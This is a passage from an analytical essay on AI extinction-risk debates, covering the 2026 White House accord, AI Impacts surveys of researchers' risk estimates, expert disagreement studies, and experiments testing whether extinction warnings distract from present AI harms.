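Four days later Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The same day, he promised never to "stifle" AI.

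The accord is in some ways weaker than the promise 16 companies made at Seoul not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Still, the American vice president had refused to make safety his subject in Paris, and nineteen months later the president signed an agreement about controls on superintelligence. The accord made the subject politically important again, but it did not return to the language of Bletchley, and its signatories were companies rather than scientists.

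The friendlier tone did not extend to everyone who worried about AI. In the same month, Mathur reported that a Pentagon-linked account had posted against effective altruism. The report appeared in a student newspaper, which is a weak source for a statement by the Department of War, so the post should carry little weight. Even if it is genuine, it is an attack on a movement and does not show whether any official treated a university researcher differently because of it.

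### Did hostility reach academics?

The clearest effect on academics was on who got to speak. At Bletchley and Seoul, governments had asked for Bengio's report and promised to use it, but in Paris they gave it almost no room. The organisers did include some people who worked on safety. The University of York's *AI Action Summit shows safe AI is a global problem* is written by an academic who spoke in the Grand Palais on a panel about trust, governance and the companies' commitments. Riana Pfefferkorn told Stanford HAI that research on safety around the summit was growing in depth and variety, with particular attention to present harms. The hostility was directed mainly at work on the risk of losing control of future systems.

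The official record contains little evidence that academics were penalized in appointments or grants. Bengio kept his position through the worst of the political change, and Britain continued funding alignment research after it dropped the word "safety". Cuts to public research in the United States are a separate matter because they affected many subjects. But a government could have quietly stopped inviting certain scientists to advise it, which no summit text would reveal.

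The change of vocabulary gave researchers who wanted a hearing in Washington or Paris in 2025 good reason to talk about security and leave out extinction. Ó hÉigeartaigh's advice to concentrate on security and the most advanced models was partly an adaptation to what the new American government would tolerate. A defence think tank published the article in which he gave this advice, even though it also warned of existential threats. For an academic in his position, the political turn of 2025 seems to have made concern about extinction harder to raise with ministers but not unsafe to hold.

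## Surveys of what AI researchers believe

The critics may have persuaded researchers, who could then fall silent about extinction without anyone punishing them. Anonymous surveys can test this, because respondents risk very little by answering honestly. The best of these surveys repeats the same questions every year or so, and its results show no fall in concern up to December 2024. The evidence since then is much weaker.

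### The baseline of October 2023

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the third survey. The team tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They found 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 per cent. The survey closed on 24 October 2023, the month Andreessen published his manifesto, so the answers came after that spring's warnings and before most of the attacks.

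Each respondent got one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". About half were asked how likely future AI advances were to cause this. Their mean answer was 16.2 per cent and their median was 5 per cent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. A quarter got a version about people's inability to control advanced AI, and their mean answer was 19.4 per cent and their median 10 per cent. The rest got the first question limited to the next 100 years, and their mean answer was 14.4 per cent and their median 5 per cent.

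Researchers' estimates changed little after the warnings of spring 2023. In 2022 the general question had a mean answer of 15.7 per cent and the same median as in 2023. On a looser question, about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes such as extinction, the mean fell from 14 to 9 per cent between the two surveys. The open letters of 2023 seem to have changed what researchers could comfortably say more than what they believed. However, only 149 people answered the general question in 2022, so AI Impacts could easily have missed a small rise.

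The researchers were less united about what to do. Seventy per cent wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research, but the definition they read included work on making algorithms easier to interpret and, in one version, on reducing bias, so a researcher who did not fear extinction could also agree. When asked what speed of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35 per cent chose slower than the current speed, 38 per cent chose faster, and 27 per cent chose no change. Just over half thought the alignment problem was very important or among the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems.

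### December 2024

The survey that Alexander cited against the regulatory-capture accusation was AI Impacts' fourth. The organisation ran it in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at the same six venues. They received 2,052 responses, about 10 per cent, and analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake.

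The general question about extinction or disempowerment allows a direct comparison, because respondents in all three years read the same wording:

| Survey | Answers to the general question | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 149 | 15.7% | 5% |
| October 2023 | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| December 2024 | Some of the 1,489 who answered any of the three versions | 18.3% | 10% |

The doubled median exaggerates the change. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 5 and 10, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when a few per cent of respondents bring the share answering 10 or more from just under half to just over half. The mean rose by only about two points, which is close to the limit of what chance could produce between samples of this size.

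Combining the answers to all versions of the question supports the same conclusion. Portfolio reports that in December 2024, 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. For 2023, Grace and colleagues reported the share giving at least 10 per cent separately for each wording, and it ranged from 41 to 51 per cent. The medians and the number of answers to each version imply a combined 2023 share of between 44 and 50 per cent. Concern therefore rose slightly or stayed the same, provided that the organisers divided respondents among the three versions in similar proportions both times.

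By then, researchers had seen critics call them doomers, dupes of large companies or heirs of eugenicists for fourteen months. California had fought over the AI safety bill SB 1047, and Governor Newsom had vetoed it. If all this had persuaded many researchers, the share giving extinction at least a 10 per cent chance should have fallen. The criticism may still have had some effect that faster AI progress hid. Between the two surveys, respondents' median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2047 to 2042, which might have made them more worried. But earlier dates don't reliably increase worry. The same forecast had moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, while answers to the general question on extinction stayed almost the same.

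The survey ended two months before the Paris summit, so it does not capture how researchers reacted to Vance's speech, the disappointment over GPT-5 or the events of 2026, although many people first read its results in the weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation. The organisers think it probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. That matters little for a question about academics.

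### Who answers, and who does not

Response rates of 10 and 15 per cent leave considerable doubt about the results. According to the subheading of Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the 2023 survey "may have been biased toward an alarmist perspective". A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) explained that such bias could arise because many AI researchers do not seem very concerned about the risks, so they may never have opened the survey and would probably have answered it differently.

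The organisers' connections add to the suspicion. Grace and colleagues thank the effective altruist William MacAskill and the donor Jaan Tallinn in their acknowledgements for help with the research. A critic can fairly wonder whether the organisers would have published a reassuring result as eagerly.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, uses AI Impacts' *FAQ* to reply to the objections. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The organisers offered every respondent 50 dollars, partly to attract people with no strong feelings about the subject. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because they objected to the questions about extinction. For comparison, she cites an analysis in which surveys sent to more than 20,000 people had an expected response rate of around 10 per cent.

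Her best evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5 per cent, the same as for the whole sample, and they are unlikely to have answered the survey because they felt strongly about the subject. Only 10.3 per cent of respondents called the subject a particular interest, which also limits how many could have been AI safety researchers.

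Grace's answers about affiliation and money are less convincing. In 2022 she tried invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford and of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on existential risk. Each combination got a response rate of 8 to 9 per cent, though she admits this was not a careful experiment. She also says funding for such work has been so easy to find that she has little reason to please anyone, but the donors' eagerness is one reason critics are suspicious. A better defence is that the organisers registered their analysis in advance and published the questions, so a critic could repeat the survey.

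In the same FAQ, Grace faults a rival survey for its 4 per cent response rate and for apparently excluding 20 per cent of completed responses. Her own December 2024 survey excluded 23 per cent of its responses. The organisers gave a reason for this, but having so many wrong recipients on the mailing list also makes the true response rate harder to work out.

So enthusiasts probably did not produce the median of 5 per cent by themselves, but the majority who did not reply may still be less worried than those who did. If researchers who ignored the December 2024 survey were only half as likely as respondents to put the risk at 10 per cent or more, the share among everyone invited would be about 28 per cent instead of 51. That share would be much less striking, but it would still amount to thousands of researchers.

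Bias in who replies affects a comparison between years only if it changed, and it may have. The response rate, with dead addresses included, fell from 14 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in 2024. If the combined share was 47 per cent in 2023, roughly the middle of the possible range, and calmer researchers then became 15 per cent less likely to reply than worried ones, the share would have risen to 51 per cent without anyone changing their mind. A few people may have declined because of their views. In 2024 the organisers asked non-respondents why they had declined. Twelve answered, and two of them mentioned consequences they hoped to prevent, including advocacy for slowing AI.

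The small rise is therefore doubtful, but a large hidden fall is harder to believe. If the true share had dropped from 47 to 40 per cent, the survey could still have shown 51 only if unworried researchers had become more than a third less likely to reply than worried ones. Nothing in the published material suggests a shift that big.

Other samples show how strongly selection can affect results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that put an adapted version of the general question to people attending an event on the subject at Harvard. Their mean answer beforehand was 50.5 per cent, three times that of the AI researchers in 2023. The wording and date also differed, so selection may not explain the whole gap. A Czech news article, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, describes twelve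 video interviews with current and former staff of AI companies, in which one former OpenAI researcher puts the chance of extinction at about half. The interviewers recruited through their own contacts and admit that the group is not representative.

### What a respondent means by 5 per cent

The answers also depend on the wording of the question. In 2023, researchers asked about extinction from a failure to control advanced AI gave higher probabilities than those asked about extinction from AI advances in general. But any extinction caused by uncontrolled AI is also caused by AI advances, so the narrower event cannot be more likely. Mentioning loss of control probably brought a vivid example to mind. Means from different versions of the question should therefore never be presented as a trend.

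Karger and co-authors found a much larger effect in a 2023 study of college graduates. Some of the graduates first read examples of low probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of graduates who answered in the usual way.

Grace doubts that AI researchers would react as strongly to examples of unlikely events. AI Impacts argues that someone who really believed the chance was 0.0001 per cent would round it to 0 or 1, and would be unlikely to write 5. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject, and had presumably already come across such examples, also gave numbers that were similar to the rest or slightly higher. These are good reasons to think that the researchers don't really mean one in a million. But the 5 per cent figure is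 still not a measurement of the danger, and Grace herself calls the experts' predictions inconsistent and unreliable.

She also concedes that the question covers permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction, and that nobody knows how respondents divide their probability between the two. She suspects from their written comments that many have something other than literal extinction in mind. Headline writers tend to miss this, but it makes "Researchers give a 10 per cent chance of human extinction" a careless summary.

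Concern about AI risk is ordinary among researchers, which matters more for academics' reputations than the exact numbers do. In every survey since 2016, the median respondent has given an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5 per cent. In 2023 AI Impacts checked several groups, including academia and industry, and each had a median of at least 5 per cent. A professor who puts the risk at 5 or 10 per cent is close to the middle of the respondents in her field.

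### The tool and the agent

Researchers' probability estimates do little to explain why they disagree. Severin Field tried to find out in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by asking 111 experts how much they agreed with nine statements. He emailed 1,090 people, and about 10 per cent responded. Most of those he approached had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. He also approached about 100 doctoral students, some contacts from LinkedIn and participants in an AI safety fellowship at Cambridge. Two thirds of the respondents were academic researchers.

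Field found two sets of opinions that tended to go together:

- *AI as a controllable tool.* People with this outlook think future AI will have no goals of its own, that we can always turn it off if it misbehaves, and that others overstate catastrophic risks. They want AGI sooner and know less of the vocabulary of AI safety.
- *AI as an uncontrollable agent.* People with this outlook expect advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control. They want more caution, know more about AI safety research and are more likely to do it for a living.

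This describes the quarrel between Narayanan and Kapoor and their opponents fairly well, but members of each camp agree with one another less than the labels suggest. Field linked two opinions if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at 0.25 one answer accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the other. Many respondents must have held a mix of views from both camps.

Field's abstract reports 78 per cent agreement that technical researchers should be concerned, one point higher than his detailed results. A larger discrepancy concerns instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as staying switched on. The abstract reports that only 21 per cent of experts had heard of it. But in the detailed results, 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves 37 per cent who knew at least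 a little about it. The 21 per cent therefore cannot be the share who had heard of it.

Field suggests that unfamiliarity with such concepts influences how people assess the risk, because the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with them. But worry about AI could equally lead people to read about the concepts. The roughly ten safety researchers in the sample may also account for much of the pattern. They knew the concepts well and were very worried, so including them could produce a correlation between knowledge and worry across the whole sample even if academics who knew more were no more worried.

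On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the academics averaged 3.95 for the statement that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 3.27 for the statement that people overstate those risks. The safety researchers averaged 4.71 and 1.57. A typical academic in this sample approves of concern but suspects the most concerned people of exaggerating. If that view is common, working on catastrophic risk should not shock a researcher's department, though announcing that extinction is likely might.

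Academics may also doubt particular routes to disaster more than company researchers do. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more sceptical than people at the leading companies that it would cause explosive growth in AI's abilities. The sample is too small to support percentages, so it only suggests how the two groups differ.

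### How 3 per cent and one half can both be true

A much lower figure, credited to a Nature feature of April 2026, is that about 3 per cent of AI scientists name extinction as their top worry. The credit does not establish who answered, what they were asked or which answers they could choose from, so the figure deserves little weight until somebody traces it to a survey. It is also easy to confuse with an earlier forecasting tournament's estimate of about a 3 per cent probability that AI causes human extinction this century, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

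Even if the figure is right, it need not contradict the finding that half of AI researchers give extinction or severe disempowerment a chance of at least 10 per cent. In the example below, 100 researchers have probabilities that match the December 2024 results, and each names a single greatest worry about AI. The first two columns follow the survey, and the last two are invented.

| Probability given to extinction or severe disempowerment | Researchers | Name extinction first | Name something else first |
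|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 49 | 0 | 49 |
| From 10% to below 25% | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 25% or more | 26 | 3 | 23 |
| Total | 100 | 3 | 97 |

In this group, 51 people give at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or disempowerment, but only three name extinction first when asked what worries them. The other 48 could have several reasons. One might think AI is 90 per cent likely to flood elections with lies within five years and 10 per cent likely to end humanity one day. If she takes "worry" to mean what she expects to happen, she will name the lies. Another might name "loss of control" or "concentration of power". Both could lead to the disempowerment in the probability question, but whoever counts the answers may put them in separate categories.

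Someone who literally means a 10 per cent chance of extinction expects, on average, 800 million deaths among people now alive, more than from almost any other danger on the list. If only 3 per cent of researchers rank their worries that way, then either they do not take their own probabilities quite literally, or most of the probability is for disempowerment, or they don't weigh dangers by multiplying probability by deaths. An opponent of extinction warnings could reasonably use this against anyone who treats the survey answers as considered forecasts, but it would not be evidence that researchers think the danger absurd.

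A real panel produced a similar contrast. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts from universities, companies, governments and civil society rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds they saw each other's reasoning and could revise their answers. They judged that 18 of the risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. Yet IDM reports that when they named their top three concerns, no risk appeared on more than 26.8 per cent of the lists. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, followed by the centralisation of power.

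Some of this scatter comes from the length of the list. With 24 options and one choice each, an even split would give every option about 4 per cent, so 3 per cent would be close to average. Losses of more than 100 billion dollars were also enough to count as a catastrophe, a threshold far below extinction, so the panel's results don't directly measure how many experts fear the end of humanity. But they show that when people can choose only one worry from a long list, each worry can seem unimportant to them even if they take most of the list seriously.

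AI Impacts had found the same thing in 2023. Of the respondents who rated eleven scenarios, 86 per cent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71 per cent thought the same of worsening economic inequality. Many AI researchers therefore worry about both present harms and extinction, and a question that makes them choose between the two will not record both concerns.

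### The survey of October 2026

In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. This is probably the survey that Cybernews, an online publication, ran from 1 to 9 October. According to Playtech's Romanian article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the 103 respondents to the Cybernews survey had published or contributed to work on AI, including unreviewed preprints. Almost 40 per cent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. If the two articles describe the same survey, the rest of the majority Sandle reported must have wanted to stop development.

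The questions were too different for a comparison with the 35 per cent who preferred slower progress in 2023 to show a change of opinion. Grace and colleagues asked which speed of AI progress over five years would make people most optimistic, and did not offer stopping as an answer. Cybernews asked about the most advanced systems, and a researcher can want to restrain those while hoping for faster progress in AI for medicine. Even with a perfectly random sample, 103 answers would leave a margin of error of about ten percentage points in either direction, so the reported "more than half" could easily be less than half.

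Nearly a third of respondents found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third found it somewhat plausible. Only 7.8 per cent ruled it out. The survey captured opinion during an anxious month, a few weeks after Coxon's resignation, Amodei's call to pace the frontier and OpenAI's decision to pause training of its latest models. Still, the results suggest that researchers had not been shamed out of such opinions, at least when they could answer anonymously.

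In the same survey, however, 48.5 per cent of respondents expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 29 per cent expected it to be bad. Most thought the greatest dangers would come from how people used AI. Views were similarly mixed in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, where 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level machines more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5 per cent.

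Unease had extended beyond a small group of safety campaigners for years before Sandle's summary described it as no longer confined to them.

### What anonymous answers leave out

Respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues knew that the results would be anonymous. Hundreds, including Bengio, later let the organisers thank them by name, but this does not reveal their answers. Agreeing to be thanked is much safer than telling a hiring committee that AI might end humanity.

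The main results of the 2023 survey don't cover career harm or self-censorship. Neither do the nine statements in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, although Field complains in his abstract that the online debate has turned tribal, with name-calling such as "doomer". These surveys can show that critics had not talked researchers out of their concern by the end of 2024, but not whether researchers had become more afraid to voice it.

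One question from 2023 comes somewhat closer. The organisers asked 671 respondents to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research, and 55 per cent said to a large extent or almost entirely. These respondents may have been thinking of the public's concerns, or of fears inspired by films about killer robots. But their answer suggests that even then, a researcher who raised the subject could meet condescension from colleagues who privately gave extinction a 5 per cent chance. The published 2023 results cover only one year's answers to this question, so they cannot show whether the condescension grew.

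A better survey would ask researchers whether they had dropped a paper or grant application on existential risk because of how others might react, and whether they had judged someone else less favourably for working on the topic. It could also ask them to guess their colleagues' answers, as Michael and colleagues did in 2022. Current surveys don't distinguish researchers who discuss their concern openly from, say, an assistant professor who anonymously puts the risk at 25 per cent but leaves the subject out of her job talk.

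## Experiments on whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

A researcher can give extinction a 5 or 10 per cent chance and still think that talking about it in public does harm, because it draws attention, money and regulation away from the damage AI does now. This objection probably carries more weight among academics than the word "doomer" or the charge of regulatory capture, because people can make it without accusing anyone of lying or denying that the risk is real. If the objection is right, a colleague who signs extinction statements is hurting other people's work.

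### The objection and its premise

The best-known version of the distraction argument is Nature's June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editors argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build it, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They also complained that a homogeneous group of executives and technologists was dominating the conversation. Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social consequences, told them that letters from industry leaders were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert in this conversation".

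Researchers in AI ethics often made a simpler argument, that attention and resources are scarce. A month before the editorial, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at Oxford, urged people to focus on today's problems and not on science fiction dressed up as science. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said that putting hypothetical harms first shifts "valuable resources and legislative attention". Before ChatGPT was released, some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* already thought that stories about superintelligence might distract from pressing issues.

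The claim about scarcity assumes that the total amount of attention is fixed. Four researchers defended that assumption in the magazine Noema in July 2023, arguing that people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. But even if attention is finite, extinction warnings could draw it from topics other than AI's present harms. Suppose newspapers run 100 stories a month on the dangers of AI, 10 of them about extinction and the rest about present harms. If extinction stories rise to 40 and the total stays at 100, stories on present harms fall from 90 to 60. If the alarm raises the total to 160, stories on present harms rise to 120. The mathematician Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, describes both possibilities in general terms and concludes that evidence is needed to determine which is correct.

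The simplest reply to the editorial is that people can care about both kinds of risk, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) proposes. That works less well for budgets, where money spent on one risk is unavailable for the other. The extinction statement had also asked for a "global priority", which implies putting the risk ahead of other things. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) answered that priorities should be urgent as well as important, and pointed to the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and climate change.

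In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Torben Swoboda and co-authors take each supposed effect of extinction talk, such as more hype and investment, and ask whether it happened, whether the talk caused it, and whether it then distracted anyone. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment and also caused the extinction talk. They grant that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract from present harms.

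### What Hoes and Gilardi tested

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the largest test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited participants through the survey platform Prolific, balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and let nobody take part twice. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

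Each participant read five headlines with their opening lines, except those in the control group, who read nothing. One group read only about existential threats, another only about immediate risks and another only about benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that what each group read would differ in topic but not in style.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1 they rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this "capability" question combined two questions, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely the outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. Study 3 included all three questions.

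The table gives the effect of the existential headlines. The adjusted p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the headlines did nothing, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks, capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Existential risks, capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
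| Existential risks, capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks, capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Immediate risks, capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Immediate risks, capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks, likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Immediate risks, likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks, impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
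| Immediate risks, impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risk and, on most measures, no less worried about immediate harms. In Study 1, participants became more worried about both. Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

The only result that supports the objection is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not recur in Study 3, whose reported figures make a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely. Study 3 differed in having no British participants and in asking people to rate every statement instead of one chosen at random, but a plain average of the two results is still a fall of only about 0.15 points. Participants also rated the impact of existential outcomes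 about as high as that of immediate harms, which is odd because existential outcomes might kill everyone, so I would not draw strong conclusions from small changes in the impact ratings.

The article's title claims more than its results section, where Hoes and Gilardi say they found no *consistent* evidence of distraction. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Some people worried about existential risk went further. According to *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, Hoes checked the claim of distraction and it "simply is not true". The same post objects that she called the existential risks "sci-fi doom" when announcing the study, though that wording makes it hard to suspect her of favoring the people who warn about them.

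The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people less concerned about bias or lost jobs. They are a weaker test of distraction, because distraction is largely a failure to think about something, and a survey that asks about immediate harms reminds participants of them. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas voters and editors have to choose. Hoes and Gilardi did ask people to rank outcomes and invited them to sign a petition for responsible AI, but the article concentrates on the ratings. Participants also saw only five headlines on one day, which is not an adequate substitute for a year of coverage.

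A smaller experiment had a similar result. Friedrich surveyed students for BlueDot Impact's *Are AI safety and AI ethics memetic rivals?* and found that those prompted to think about AI safety were more supportive of solving AI ethics problems. Friedrich did this as a project for an AI safety course, so someone with less of a stake in the result should repeat it.

### Attention and money in 2023

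Experiments cannot show what happened to the field of AI ethics after the open letters. Grunewald (2023), in *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, looked for signs of it. He works in AI governance and says he is closer to the existential-risk side. He calls each of his five kinds of evidence weak on its own:

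- *Policy.* President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and transparency. Against this, three of the four roundtables on risk at the Bletchley summit covered subjects related to existential risk.
- *Search interest.* Google searches for "AI ethics", "algorithmic bias" and "copyright" rose after the spring of 2023, while those for autonomous weapons fell.
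- *Followers.* Critics such as Emily Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan gained followers on Twitter faster during and after the wave of alarm.
- *Funding.* The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League 1.33 million dollars over three years in August 2023, after 0.57 million over five years in 2021. That is nearly four times as much per year. In November ten foundations promised more than 200 million dollars for work on current harms.
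- *Environmentalism.* Campaigners seldom complain that climate change distracts from habitat loss. Grunewald doubts that this proves much, because few environmentalists care only about the nearer problem.

Grunewald also built a statistical model to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that of interest in AI generally. In the model, a rise of one standard deviation (a measure of ordinary variation) in searches about existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.4 in searches for Bender. Most of the other effects were close to zero. The model assumes that no hidden cause affects both kinds of search, which Grunewald admits is false.

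The funding figures are the most relevant to the objection, because Buolamwini said money was among the things being diverted. But the two foundations in his table, Ford and MacArthur, were already committed to AI ethics, so the table would omit a funder that might have entered the field but chose existential risk instead. Grant decisions also take many months, so a post from December 2023 may have been too early to show a shift in funding.

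Searches and follower counts are worse measures of attention to present harms. Journalists who wanted a critic of the extinction statement called Bender or Whittaker, so the alarm brought them an audience, but someone who follows Bender for her attacks on doomers may learn little about biased hiring software. The post doesn't count media coverage, which would have been the natural way to measure whether extinction crowded other dangers out of the news.

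ChatGPT raised interest in all of AI, which confounds every indicator. AI ethics could have gained in 2023, but less than it would have without the extinction letters. Grunewald's evidence therefore counts against the strong claim that the alarm left AI ethics worse off than before, but does little to rule out a smaller loss.

### Panels, editors and legislators

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is about right in concluding that the Zurich experiments weigh against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. Public concern can grow, but a panel with a fixed budget that funds a study of loss of control may have to turn down a study of discrimination, unless the new subject brought new money. Editors also have limited space, and parliamentary committees have limited hours. The experiments don't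 address Kak's complaint about who counts as an expert.

Researchers could test these points by comparing the projects that panels funded, or the witnesses that committees called, before and after 2023. Without such a comparison, the only test available is a rough one, the 2025 Paris summit. If loss of control and present harms were competing for a fixed amount of attention, present harms should have gained when the summit dropped loss of control, but much of that attention went to investment instead. One summit proves little, but it suggests that enthusiasm for AI competes with both subjects.

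The objection has also reached legislators. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition and hermeneutical injustice?*, the House of Lords said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, though it did not rule out catastrophe. Scholars kept raising the objection after the Zurich study appeared. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes existential risk as a worry that overshadows urgent problems and redirects resources. Colleagues' beliefs about distraction affect a researcher's standing more than whether those beliefs are correct.

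### Why the two communities clash

Häggström finds the hostility strange, because the AI ethics and AI safety communities both want AI to benefit people. His own work is mostly on the safety side. He found that the calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, though he had expected each side to accuse the other of stealing attention. He says people in AI safety hardly ever object to what ethicists work on, only to being told that their own subject is harmful.

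The asymmetry may have a more mundane cause. Extinction warnings got the headlines in 2023, and people who are getting attention seldom complain about how it is divided. When governments lost interest in those warnings at the Paris summit, Stuart Russell, who had helped raise them, protested that safety was being downgraded.

Häggström thinks ethicists who dismiss existential risk rarely give good arguments, so he looks for psychological causes, though he admits he is speculating. He suggests that speakers who open every talk with a joke about the Terminator may come to believe their own joke. People who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups may struggle with a danger that would kill everyone alike. He also blames his own side for appealing to the interests of people thousands of years in the future, which makes the matter sound less urgent than the claim that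 AI might kill us within years.

The suggestion about ideology is the weakest, since many of the same critics worry about climate change and nuclear war. His complaint about missing arguments is out of date, because Narayanan and Kapoor published a detailed case in 2025. His advice to drop the distant future is more useful, and his side would lose nothing by following it.

Häggström adds that accelerationists are a third party to the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety, and that people have paired the three camps in every possible way. In a public debate in June 2023, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued together against Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark. Émile Torres groups safety researchers with accelerationists because of their shared roots in the TESCREAL movements. Häggström wants ethics and safety to unite against the accelerationists because, he argues, companies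 that cannot stop a chatbot from producing racist slurs cannot be trusted to control a stronger system. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) also favours joint work on shared problems over confrontation, disengagement or polite coexistence.

### Do scientists who give warnings lose credibility?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether scientists lose credibility when they warn of an AI catastrophe, or when someone calls them doomers. Existing studies measure related attitudes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* measured the audience's beliefs about the risk, but not its opinion of the speaker. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* reports that American adults view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists, mainly because they think AI is having unintended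 consequences. People who think this might respect an AI scientist who warns them, or blame her for belonging to the field.

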